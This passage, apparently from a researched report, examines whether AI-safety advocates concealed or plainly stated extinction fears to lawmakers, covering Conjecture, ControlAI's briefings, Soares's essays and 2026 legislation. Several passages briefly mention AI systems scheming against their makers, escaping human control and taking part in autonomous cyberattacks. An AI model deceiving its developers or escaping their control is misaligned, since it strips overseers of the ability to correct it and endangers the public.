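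Leahy was an awkward person to make the case, because people accused his own company, Conjecture, of similar conduct. Habryka wrote that Gabe had pressed him a few months earlier to delete LessWrong comments criticising OpenAI, arguing that they would damage diplomatic relations with the company. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different account from her former colleagues, but she too thought that Conjecture often knowingly misled people by leaving things out.

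### What Habryka and OliviaJ would accept

Habryka and OliviaJ began their dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, in response to Leahy's essay. They disliked its tone but agreed with much of it, and they distinguished kinds of conduct that Leahy had treated as one.

| Conduct | Habryka | OliviaJ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving extinction out of a meeting | Sympathetic, if the listener has no background in the subject | Leans towards fine, if it would take too long to explain |
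| Mentioning it briefly and moving on | Gave no separate view | Often tempted to do it, but worried that it hides how afraid people are |
| Understating one's own estimate of the risk | Gave no separate view | Dislikes it |
| Evading or denying it when asked | Condemns evasion, with Matheny as his example | Wants people to answer direct questions honestly |
| Asking others to conceal affiliations | Condemns it | Dislikes asking others to play them down; unsure about asking them not to raise the subject |

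Neither of them described anyone flatly denying a fear of extinction when an official asked. The closest example they gave was Matheny's "I do not know," which was arguably an answer to a different question.

Habryka was angriest about hidden affiliations. He said he had heard from a number of effective altruists in Washington that people there recruited others who shared their concerns into important posts, asked them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked. His account was second-hand and named no one. OliviaJ described a milder experience of her own. A few people in AI governance, none of them in Washington, had told her that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they had met, and wanted her to do the same. This upset her because telling the truth would make her look disloyal.

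Asking other people to hold back does more damage than one person holding back. An official who suspects that an adviser is withholding something can ask somebody else, but that does not help if the adviser has already asked everyone else to stay quiet too. Habryka pointed out that such a request also hides the harm it causes, because the people who could report the harm have agreed to say nothing.

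### The onion test in a Senate office

Several people in these arguments cited a rule from Messinger and Critch's *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, which compares a person or an organisation to an onion. Everyone sees the outer layers, while only friends or senior colleagues see the inner ones. Each layer may hide what is inside it but must not mislead people about it. Somebody who says "I usually treat my health information as private" passes, because a friend who later hears about the speaker's gout and diabetes already knew there was health information they hadn't been told. In a meeting with an official, the test is whether the official would be surprised if they later learned everything the speaker thinks.

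In an invented case, an analyst at a think tank has twenty minutes with an aide to a senator who worries about bioterrorism. The senator is considering a bill that would require companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons and to tell the government about every very large training run. The analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, nearly all of it from loss of control. A fellowship pays the analyst's salary, and Open Philanthropy pays for most of the fellowship.

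Suppose the analyst talks only about bioweapons. Everything the analyst says is true, and it persuades the aide. A month later, an industry lobbyist offers to support the testing rule if the senator drops the reporting rule. The aide accepts because she thinks the analyst cared most about testing, when the analyst actually cared more about reporting. That evening she finds an old blog post in which the analyst explains the one in five, so the analyst has failed the test as well.

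Now suppose the analyst starts by saying that the bill would help with the senator's concern, but that a bigger worry is AI that nobody can control, which might kill everyone. The analyst adds that the reporting rule matters most for that risk. This takes about fifteen seconds and leaves nineteen minutes to discuss pathogens. The aide may think the analyst a little odd, but the blog post will not shock her, and she will know to call before trading the reporting rule away.

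A vaguer disclosure would be harder to judge. If the analyst said only that there was "some risk" of losing control, the aide would probably imagine something like one in a thousand and be surprised to learn that the analyst's estimate was one in five. OliviaJ objected to this kind of understatement. The analyst could avoid it by giving the number and adding that many colleagues would put the risk lower.

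The test also covers affiliations. The analyst need not list the parties they go to, but if they say only "I'm on a technology fellowship," the aide could later read Politico and find that she had been left with a false impression. One more sentence, naming the main donor and its interest in catastrophic risk, would prevent that. And if the aide says she plans to get an independent opinion from someone who is the analyst's housemate, keeping quiet would let her count two opinions where there may be only one.

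In a comment titled *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a reader of the dialogue similarly proposed explaining the existential stakes in terms the listener can follow, showing how the proposals fit the listener's more immediate concerns, and then listening, no longer treating the conversation as a job of persuasion. The reader admitted to having very limited experience of Washington, but Dario Amodei had done nearly the same at the Senate hearing that July. He named the larger danger before talking about bioweapons, and it did him no visible harm.

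Passing the test can still backfire, because an aide who hears "might kill everyone" in the first minute may stop listening, as people in Washington had long feared. The invented meeting goes well only because it was written that way.

### Stigma and ordinary tact

People who kept quiet about effective altruism in 2023 had reason to be afraid. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and the movement's most famous donor, had been arrested on fraud charges, and some of the press coverage was hostile. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Bordelon quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the movement a cult and said its members gave themselves away by using three initials, as Bankman-Fried did. Others told him about a group house in Northwest Washington and a taste for polyamory. An anonymous source described "an epic infiltration". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that experts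 disagreed about existential risk and that people should weigh the arguments. A junior staffer who read that article could reasonably have decided not to mention the movement at work.

OliviaJ thought the common accusations against effective altruism over FTX, ties to AI companies and an out-of-touch elite were partly fair. She thought it was wrong to say that members were serving billionaires' interests or did not care about people. She was bothered that journalists usually reported the reasons for suspicion and left out the serious thinking. Her provisional rule was that people could keep their distance from effective altruism and avoid bringing it up, so long as they were honest when asked and did not ask others to play it down.

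Habryka set a higher bar for concealment. He did not object to people hiding from an authoritarian government, or to gay people hiding from a hostile society, because the listener was likely to do something quite unreasonable with the truth. He did not think a listener's mistaken suspicions were enough to justify hiding. After FTX, he also thought the suspicions were sensible and that the public had a good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. Bankman-Fried had been very successful at influencing financial regulation in Washington, and Habryka said he could not really distinguish his methods from those of other effective altruists, though he noticed some difference.

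The remaining defence is that everyone in Washington speaks to the listener's concerns. A solar lobbyist talks about jobs in one office and carbon in the next, and no aide feels deceived. This is true, and it covers most of what safety-motivated people did. But the aide knows whom the lobbyist works for and can discount the talk of jobs accordingly. She can't do the same for a fellow who arrives as a neutral expert, so the defence is weaker when a fellow's affiliations are less visible.

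### What the exposure cost

Habryka and OliviaJ talked a few weeks after the first Politico article, and both were glad it had appeared. OliviaJ thought the revelations had so far done very little to block anyone's work. Habryka was more worried about the future. He could imagine a reaction like McCarthyism, in which officials suddenly noticed a close-knit group with shared beliefs inside the government, couldn't tell who belonged to it, and saw paranoia as their only option.

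The first formal complaint came on 14 December 2023, when six members of the House, including the science committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute. They complained that the agency planned to award research money without open competition, and that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two anonymous sources said that RAND was one of the intended recipients. The lawmakers did not name RAND as a recipient, though in a footnote they criticised one of its reports for lacking academic peer review. The agency replied that it had decided nothing and was exploring a competitive process. If RAND lost a grant over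 this, that is the closest thing to a measurable penalty, but the lawmakers were complaining about procedure and evidence, and speaking more openly about extinction would not have addressed their complaint.

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about outside groups that pay the salaries of officials working on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he cited Bordelon's first article as grounds for concern (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). In September he wrote to Matheny, demanding that he explain RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI and identify everyone at RAND who had worked on it (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). He cited another Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written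 drafts, mainly for the section that made developers of powerful models report to the government. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz's account of the network is unreliable. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, which it was not. He also said that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it at the end of 2023, according to VentureBeat. Cruz's main accusation was that the government wanted to use AI rules to censor conservatives, which had little to do with extinction. He used the funding to support this existing complaint, and the connections helped his case more because they looked like something a reporter had needed to uncover. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign groups, particularly the Centre for the Governance of AI, for possible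 unregistered lobbying, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

The dispute seems to have done little to reduce the network's influence at first. Biden signed the executive order, to which RAND had contributed, 17 days after Bordelon's article came out. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, the Washington Examiner found, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. A Republican senator's inquiry had evidently not deterred Republican offices from taking fellows. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that officials had been tracking AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington, and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. If he was right, officials had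 less reason to feel betrayed than Habryka feared.

Press scrutiny continued in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under the law that covers outside staff. The article raised a possible conflict of interest, but the same records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

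The hostility that Habryka predicted arrived in September 2026, though not quite in the form he expected. The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" online, and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes these attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. Trump's officials were attacking a belief that effective altruists had stated publicly for years, so more openness in 2019 would probably not have spared them. The attacks did not make the belief unpopular. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Advocates in Washington now shared this fear with most of the public,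 but had more reason than ever to keep quiet about the movement.

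## What happened when people told legislators plainly, 2023 to 2026

For years, people in AI policy had predicted that congressional offices would stop taking someone seriously if they talked about extinction. Anyone could have tested this by raising the subject in a meeting, but few people had tried before May 2023. Since then, someone working with the Center for AI Safety has discussed the danger with dozens of congressional staffers, and ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has done so with hundreds of lawmakers in several countries. Both report hardly any ridicule, but also few cases in which a listener risked or gave up anything to address the danger.

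### Fifty to seventy meetings in Congress

The earliest detailed account is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue in which hath interviews Orpheus, who was working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted ten to twenty people in AI governance. One fairly prominent person told Orpheus not to go. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer about anything, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk, so the warnings about how Congress would react came largely from people who had never raised the subject there.

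Orpheus got the meetings by emailing technology staffers who had never heard of them. Most of those who replied were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Orpheus explained that they worked on "global security risks from advanced AI" and described ideas for licensing the most powerful systems. They had helped draft the extinction statement, and mentioned it too after it came out on 30 May. Then they waited for questions. Staffers often asked about extinction, but also about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without losing to China.

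Most staffers Orpheus spoke to had no strong opinion and were grateful to anyone who would explain what a language model was. Orpheus had expected them to say that extinction sounded like science fiction. Some said they were already quite worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to *The Terminator*, which Jason Matheny had used in 2019 to reassure people about AI.

The staffers were friendly, but few did much afterwards. About one office in ten was thinking of writing a bill or joining someone else's. Two staffers introduced Orpheus to a member of Congress, and about four cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. Many others seemed sincerely concerned and were glad somebody else was dealing with it. Orpheus concluded that people very rarely go from believing something could end humanity to thinking they should work on it.

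This is good evidence that by the summer of 2023 a visitor could mention extinction in Congress without being asked to leave. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because Orpheus usually listed that danger among others and rarely made it the main point. They later said they would emphasise loss of control more if they did this again. They also opened by talking about global security, which was the older Washington habit.

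Politeness also hides some of the harm. Orpheus pointed out that staffers are supposed to be kind and would never tell visitors they had wasted everyone's time. If an office took Orpheus less seriously afterwards, as in the case OliviaJ had heard of second-hand, the only sign would have been an unanswered email, and busy offices also leave emails from people they like unanswered.

The pressure to be indirect came more from other safety-motivated people than from Congress. Orpheus was surprised by how strongly Washington's AI safety culture discouraged them and their peers from saying what they thought. Orpheus still believed that some people in the city would lose influence by being completely direct.

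Staffers kept asking for a draft bill, which Orpheus had not brought. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* reports that Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy had met more than 50 staffers and were drafting a model bill to meet this demand. Before 2023, many advocates had kept quiet about existential risk partly because they had little to ask for. Orpheus's meetings suggest that this was a better reason for silence than the fear of being laughed at.

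### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began a more systematic attempt in Britain in December 2024. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians they had never met, briefed those who agreed to a meeting, and asked them to sign a public statement. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three of them signed. People had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement.

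García Martínez told parliamentarians that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies had called for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and handed over the list of names. She had found that if she said herself that AI might kill everyone, the listener would ask "How so?" and she would have to prove it, without the standing of a famous scientist. Some parliamentarians were surprised, even uncomfortable, to see that the people building the technology had signed. She then explained what worried the signatories, starting with how developers train AI systems and how little they understand the results. She warned other advocates against bringing up systems that scheme against their makers before explaining this.

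Most of the objections García Martínez met were not about science fiction. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was confident that if a company's AI became too dangerous, its board would stop it. Some suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She would reply that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had warned of it too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Others doubted that governments could manage such powerful technology when they had failed to control social media. An advocate can answer all of these objections in a meeting, but ridicule is harder to answer.

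*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed later figures. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Their figures and those from other accounts show how the results differ between countries.

| Where | Period | People briefed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, by Orpheus | May to June 2023 | Staffers, in about 50 to 70 meetings | About four strong allies |
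| Britain, by ControlAI | December 2024 to May 2026 | 160 or more meetings | 125 signatures |
| Canada, by ControlAI | July 2025 to November 2026 | More than 135 lawmakers | More than 40 public supporters |
| US Congress, by ControlAI | About nine months to May 2026 | 18 members, and staff in more than 90 offices | No number of supporters given |

The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), written by the AI safety researcher who gave the briefings. On an undated page about its American work, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff and more than 195,000 messages from constituents, but it lists no American signatories there. Connor Leahy, who accused his colleagues of cowardice in 2023, now runs ControlAI's American work.

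### What a British signature is worth

The British statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. This is true, so a parliamentarian who thinks they are all mistaken could still sign it. The second praises specialised AI for benefiting growth, innovation and public services, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to introduce the binding rules on powerful AI that it has promised.

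So the signatories' own claims are about security, and the statement presents extinction as someone else's warning. ControlAI's briefings were plain, but its statement showed some of the caution that its staff criticise. This may have been good drafting, since it gave nervous politicians something to point to, but it means that the 125 signatures can't be counted as declarations that AI might end humanity.

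The listeners had also chosen to listen. As lgonza reports, about 48.5 percent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, but all the signatories together made up only about 8.9 percent of the country's parliamentarians. Anyone who found the subject absurd could have ignored the email. Nor did every signature need a meeting. If there were about 160 meetings, a success rate of 48.5 percent would account for at most

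160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures,

leaving about 47 people who signed by email or before their meeting had begun.

The success rate rose from one in three in the first months to about one in two. García Martínez and her colleagues may have improved their pitch, AI had improved, and by then they could show each new listener a list of peers who had already signed. An advocate today would benefit from all three, which somebody asking for a first signature in 2019 would not have had.

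ControlAI's figures can't separate the effect of plain speech from that of persistence, because its staff gave everyone much the same message. A fairer test would send some lawmakers a speaker who talks about extinction and others a speaker who talks about security, chosen at random, and compare how they respond. Suppose that one message wins over a third of listeners and the other wins over half. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, a researcher would need for each message about

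7.84 × (⅓ × ⅔ + ½ × ½) ÷ (½ − ⅓)² ≈ 133 meetings,

where 7.84 is a standard factor that reflects those two choices. That makes roughly 270 meetings in all. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, according to Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, so an experiment on this scale is within an advocacy group's reach. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines, by contrast, measured how worried members of the public became, rather than what a lawmaker thought of the person giving the warning.

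ControlAI compares better with other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in a year, but polls already showed 61 percent of the public in favour of a vote. ControlAI had about three people briefing British politicians and started with no contacts. The campaigns asked for different things, so their numbers aren't really comparable, but given these results it is hard to argue that extinction was an unusually hopeless subject for a lobbyist by 2025.

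### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares wrote the best-known argument for speaking plainly while he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were preparing to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat extinction as a shameful topic if an advocate does, and will find it easier to take seriously if the advocate presents it as an obvious and serious danger. Soares meant courage in what advocates say, and did not recommend being rude or overconfident.

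He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

The story shows a drawback of caution that its defenders seldom consider. The official already shared the fear the guests were hiding, and could easily have gone home thinking the experts were less worried than he or she was. But Soares could not name the official, and one dinner is weak evidence of what a typical member of Congress believes.

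His evidence from the book is easier to check. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares had expected a much worse response. He also reported that most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had yet been willing to endorse it in public.

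The difference between private praise and public silence matters because the old fear was partly about what happens in public. A congresswoman who agrees with Soares over dinner risks little, but if she publicly endorses a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, her next opponent can quote it against her. She might also refuse because she dislikes the book's certainty or its policies. Still, politicians' behaviour in 2025 fits a milder version of the old advice, that officials will listen to talk of extinction but hesitate to repeat it.

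Soares and a friend drew different lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have survived. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thought politicians had misread the bill as a way for big companies to protect themselves from competitors. This didn't surprise him, because annual reports seemed too small a request from people who really believed that everyone might die.

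He admitted that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed. The 2022 law on catastrophic risk also weakens his explanation, because it combined a warning about extinction with modest demands, and hardly anyone seems to have found this suspicious. A mild request does not always make a grave warning look dishonest. But that law cost companies nothing, while SB 1047 would have imposed duties on them, so they had a reason to fight it however its supporters described the danger.

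The friend was impressed by the endorsements, which were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept. But the friend pointed out that courage working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. Its success in 2025 is even weaker evidence that it would have worked in 2019.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a later piece by Soares, adds a practical reason for candour. When advocates present an argument they consider secondary as their main point, it tends not to quite make sense. A listener who notices will decide that the speaker is confused or holding something back, and will look for a more reliable adviser. This seems right about someone who talks about deepfakes while worrying about extinction. It applies less to warnings about bioweapons, because many of the people who gave officials those warnings did consider bioweapons a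 serious danger.

### Winning the wrong law

Plain speech may also matter after a bill passes. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, an online essay from 2023, argued that a law sold on other grounds could make the real danger harder to address. For example, advocates might persuade a government to act on AI that helps with bioweapons, or that users can trick into breaking its rules. Companies might then spend heavily, solve both problems and keep building more powerful systems. The advocates would have to return to the same officials and explain that they had been worried about something else all along, when everyone thought the matter was settled.

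Commenters replied that advocates could support modest rules and mention extinction too. One of them defended imperfect laws with some invented odds. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI will improve gradually enough for people to react to early accidents, and a 20 percent chance that it will improve too suddenly. If imperfect laws have an even chance of preventing disaster in the gradual case and no chance in the sudden one, their overall chance of success is

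0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 percent.

A strategy that had a 5 percent chance in either case would succeed only 5 percent of the time. The result depends entirely on the assumed odds, and someone who expected sudden progress would reach the opposite conclusion. The commenter was also defending imperfect laws rather than silence, and wanted people to keep talking about extinction so that governments would respond sensibly to a serious accident. The essay's author has since partly changed their mind.

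### Alfour's "spectre"

In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, made a broader accusation in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He wrote that for a decade the community had kept producing clever alternatives to telling the public and politicians about the risk of extinction, a habit he called the spectre. He thought the habit felt like professionalism to the people who had it, and that it also protected their status and their friendships with people at AI companies. As a result, he argued, they had informed the public ten years too late.

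He thought advocates had to get a lawmaker's attention, inform them, persuade them and help them act. He considered persuasion the easiest step, because politicians do not want to die either. Most of those ControlAI met had never heard of the danger. He cited 112 British supporters as proof that experts had been wrong to warn him about the Overton window.

The sharpest critic in the discussion of the essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The critic searched for what five of those 35 had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. In the same month, 33 members had signed a motion about the harm chatbots might do to children and vulnerable adults, so it was not unusual for a few dozen members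 to sign a critical statement about AI. Alfour answered that he had set out to show that the experts' warnings were wrong, not to report on ControlAI's impact.

He is right that 35 signatures refute the claim that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction. But he had also accused other organisations of wasting money and talent on work that does not succeed, and to support that he needed evidence that his own approach works better. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. Information might be enough for the first kind, but the second requires politicians who are truly convinced.

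ControlAI had not always followed Alfour's advice. When it was short of money, it had apparently used a more respectable topic as a substitute for extinction, a practice it now condemns. Alfour acknowledged that it had earlier run short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, to get funding. In the discussion, Oliver Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

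The claim about ten lost years is the hardest to support. Alfour wrote that the evidence he shares most often is the 2023 extinction statement, and García Martínez built her opening around it because she lacked the authority to make the case alone. Nobody could have shown a senator that list of signatories in 2016, when Bengio and other leading researchers still thought human-level AI was decades away.

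By the autumn of 2026 some British politicians had gone beyond signing the original statement and were supporting a ban on superintelligence, which is much more demanding. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government gave an ordinary political refusal, replying that a ban was not the right approach. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others in favour of the technology, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza.

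Another criticism is that a respectable message can still attract too few people. In 2026, after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that protests about future superintelligence could draw only a limited number of supporters. It also suggested that the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into ordinary politics. By 2026, people who had kept quiet in 2019 for fear of not being taken seriously also had to worry that those who believed the warning would have nothing useful to do about it.

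### The return to security in 2025

The word "safety" had become a liability in Washington. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Advocates who wanted a meeting with the new administration had good reason to talk about security and China again. In his essay, published the same month, Soares complained that many people who understood the danger, especially in Washington, were still avoiding talking about it.

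Soares noted that Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that Vice President JD Vance had said it would protect established companies. But Vance had also read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about AI escaping human control. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. This answer discouraged some of Soares's friends, but it encouraged Soares because Vance was at least discussing the danger. Both reactions are reasonable, since Vance took loss of control seriously enough to consider it but gave competition with China as a reason not to stop.

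His answer illustrates a problem that Orpheus described in a review of the 2023 meetings, written around the time Trump returned to office. Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology is to develop it first, so that no adversary can surprise the United States with it. This makes sense if the danger comes from the adversary, but it does not help if the technology itself may act against whoever builds it. An official who has heard only about security will therefore follow the usual plan and see nothing wrong with it.

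Orpheus still saw a place for talking about American interests. Officials judge even an international agreement by what it does for the United States, so an advocate who appeals to the interests of humanity as a whole will persuade few of them. But Orpheus thought most officials already accepted that AI mattered for national security, and that they now needed a clear explanation of how an AI system could come to pursue the wrong aims and why that made the usual plan unsafe. This is a sensible compromise, and advocates could have adopted it in 2019, though with fewer worrying experiments to cite.

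### How Washington talked about losing control in 2026

Officials still occasionally mentioned catastrophe. In May 2024 the US Senate roadmap on AI by Chuck Schumer and three colleagues listed possible doomsday scenarios among the technology's risks, after jobs and national security. On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee invited company executives and academics to a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that members raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran, and its headline includes the words "fears of destruction followed".

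The larger change came after AI systems were involved in several serious cyber incidents. By September, members of both parties were proposing laws amid growing concern about developers losing control of their most advanced models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Three years earlier, Orpheus had put loss of control in the middle of a list to avoid dwelling on it.

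This is also a reason not to give advocates too much credit. An official who has read about an AI system breaking into a computer network does not need to follow a long argument about superintelligence to worry about loss of control. The incidents drew attention to that risk, as ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI in general, and they would have alarmed Congress even without ControlAI's emails. They may also have narrowed what "loss of control" means. The people who came to Washington in 2016 were afraid of losing control permanently, whereas a company that loses control of a model for a weekend has had a security failure that it can investigate and fix.

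A few members of Congress clearly meant the permanent kind. In September Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, as Common Dreams reported. He was responding to warnings from employees of AI companies and, like García Martínez, relied on the authority of insiders. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the American and British bills to a growing fear of systems escaping human control.

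Two weeks after the midterm elections, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed seven federal bills and drafts, including an AI Incident Reporting Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, and judged only the Sanders and Casar ban substantially more ambitious than the rest. A bipartisan safety law seemed possible in the next session. Volunteers from PauseAI, which wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt work on the most advanced AI, had also been asking congressional offices for public statements about extinction. One volunteer found the meetings "hard to evaluate" but broadly encouraging, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

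The details of any new law were still undecided, and some could matter more than whether its sponsors mentioned extinction. According to ethanelasky, under several drafts the government would license independent organisations to check AI systems. People involved in the drafting had suggested conditions that might exclude METR and Apollo Research, which test whether models deceive people or act on their own. One possible condition was that every licensed tester must be a for-profit company.
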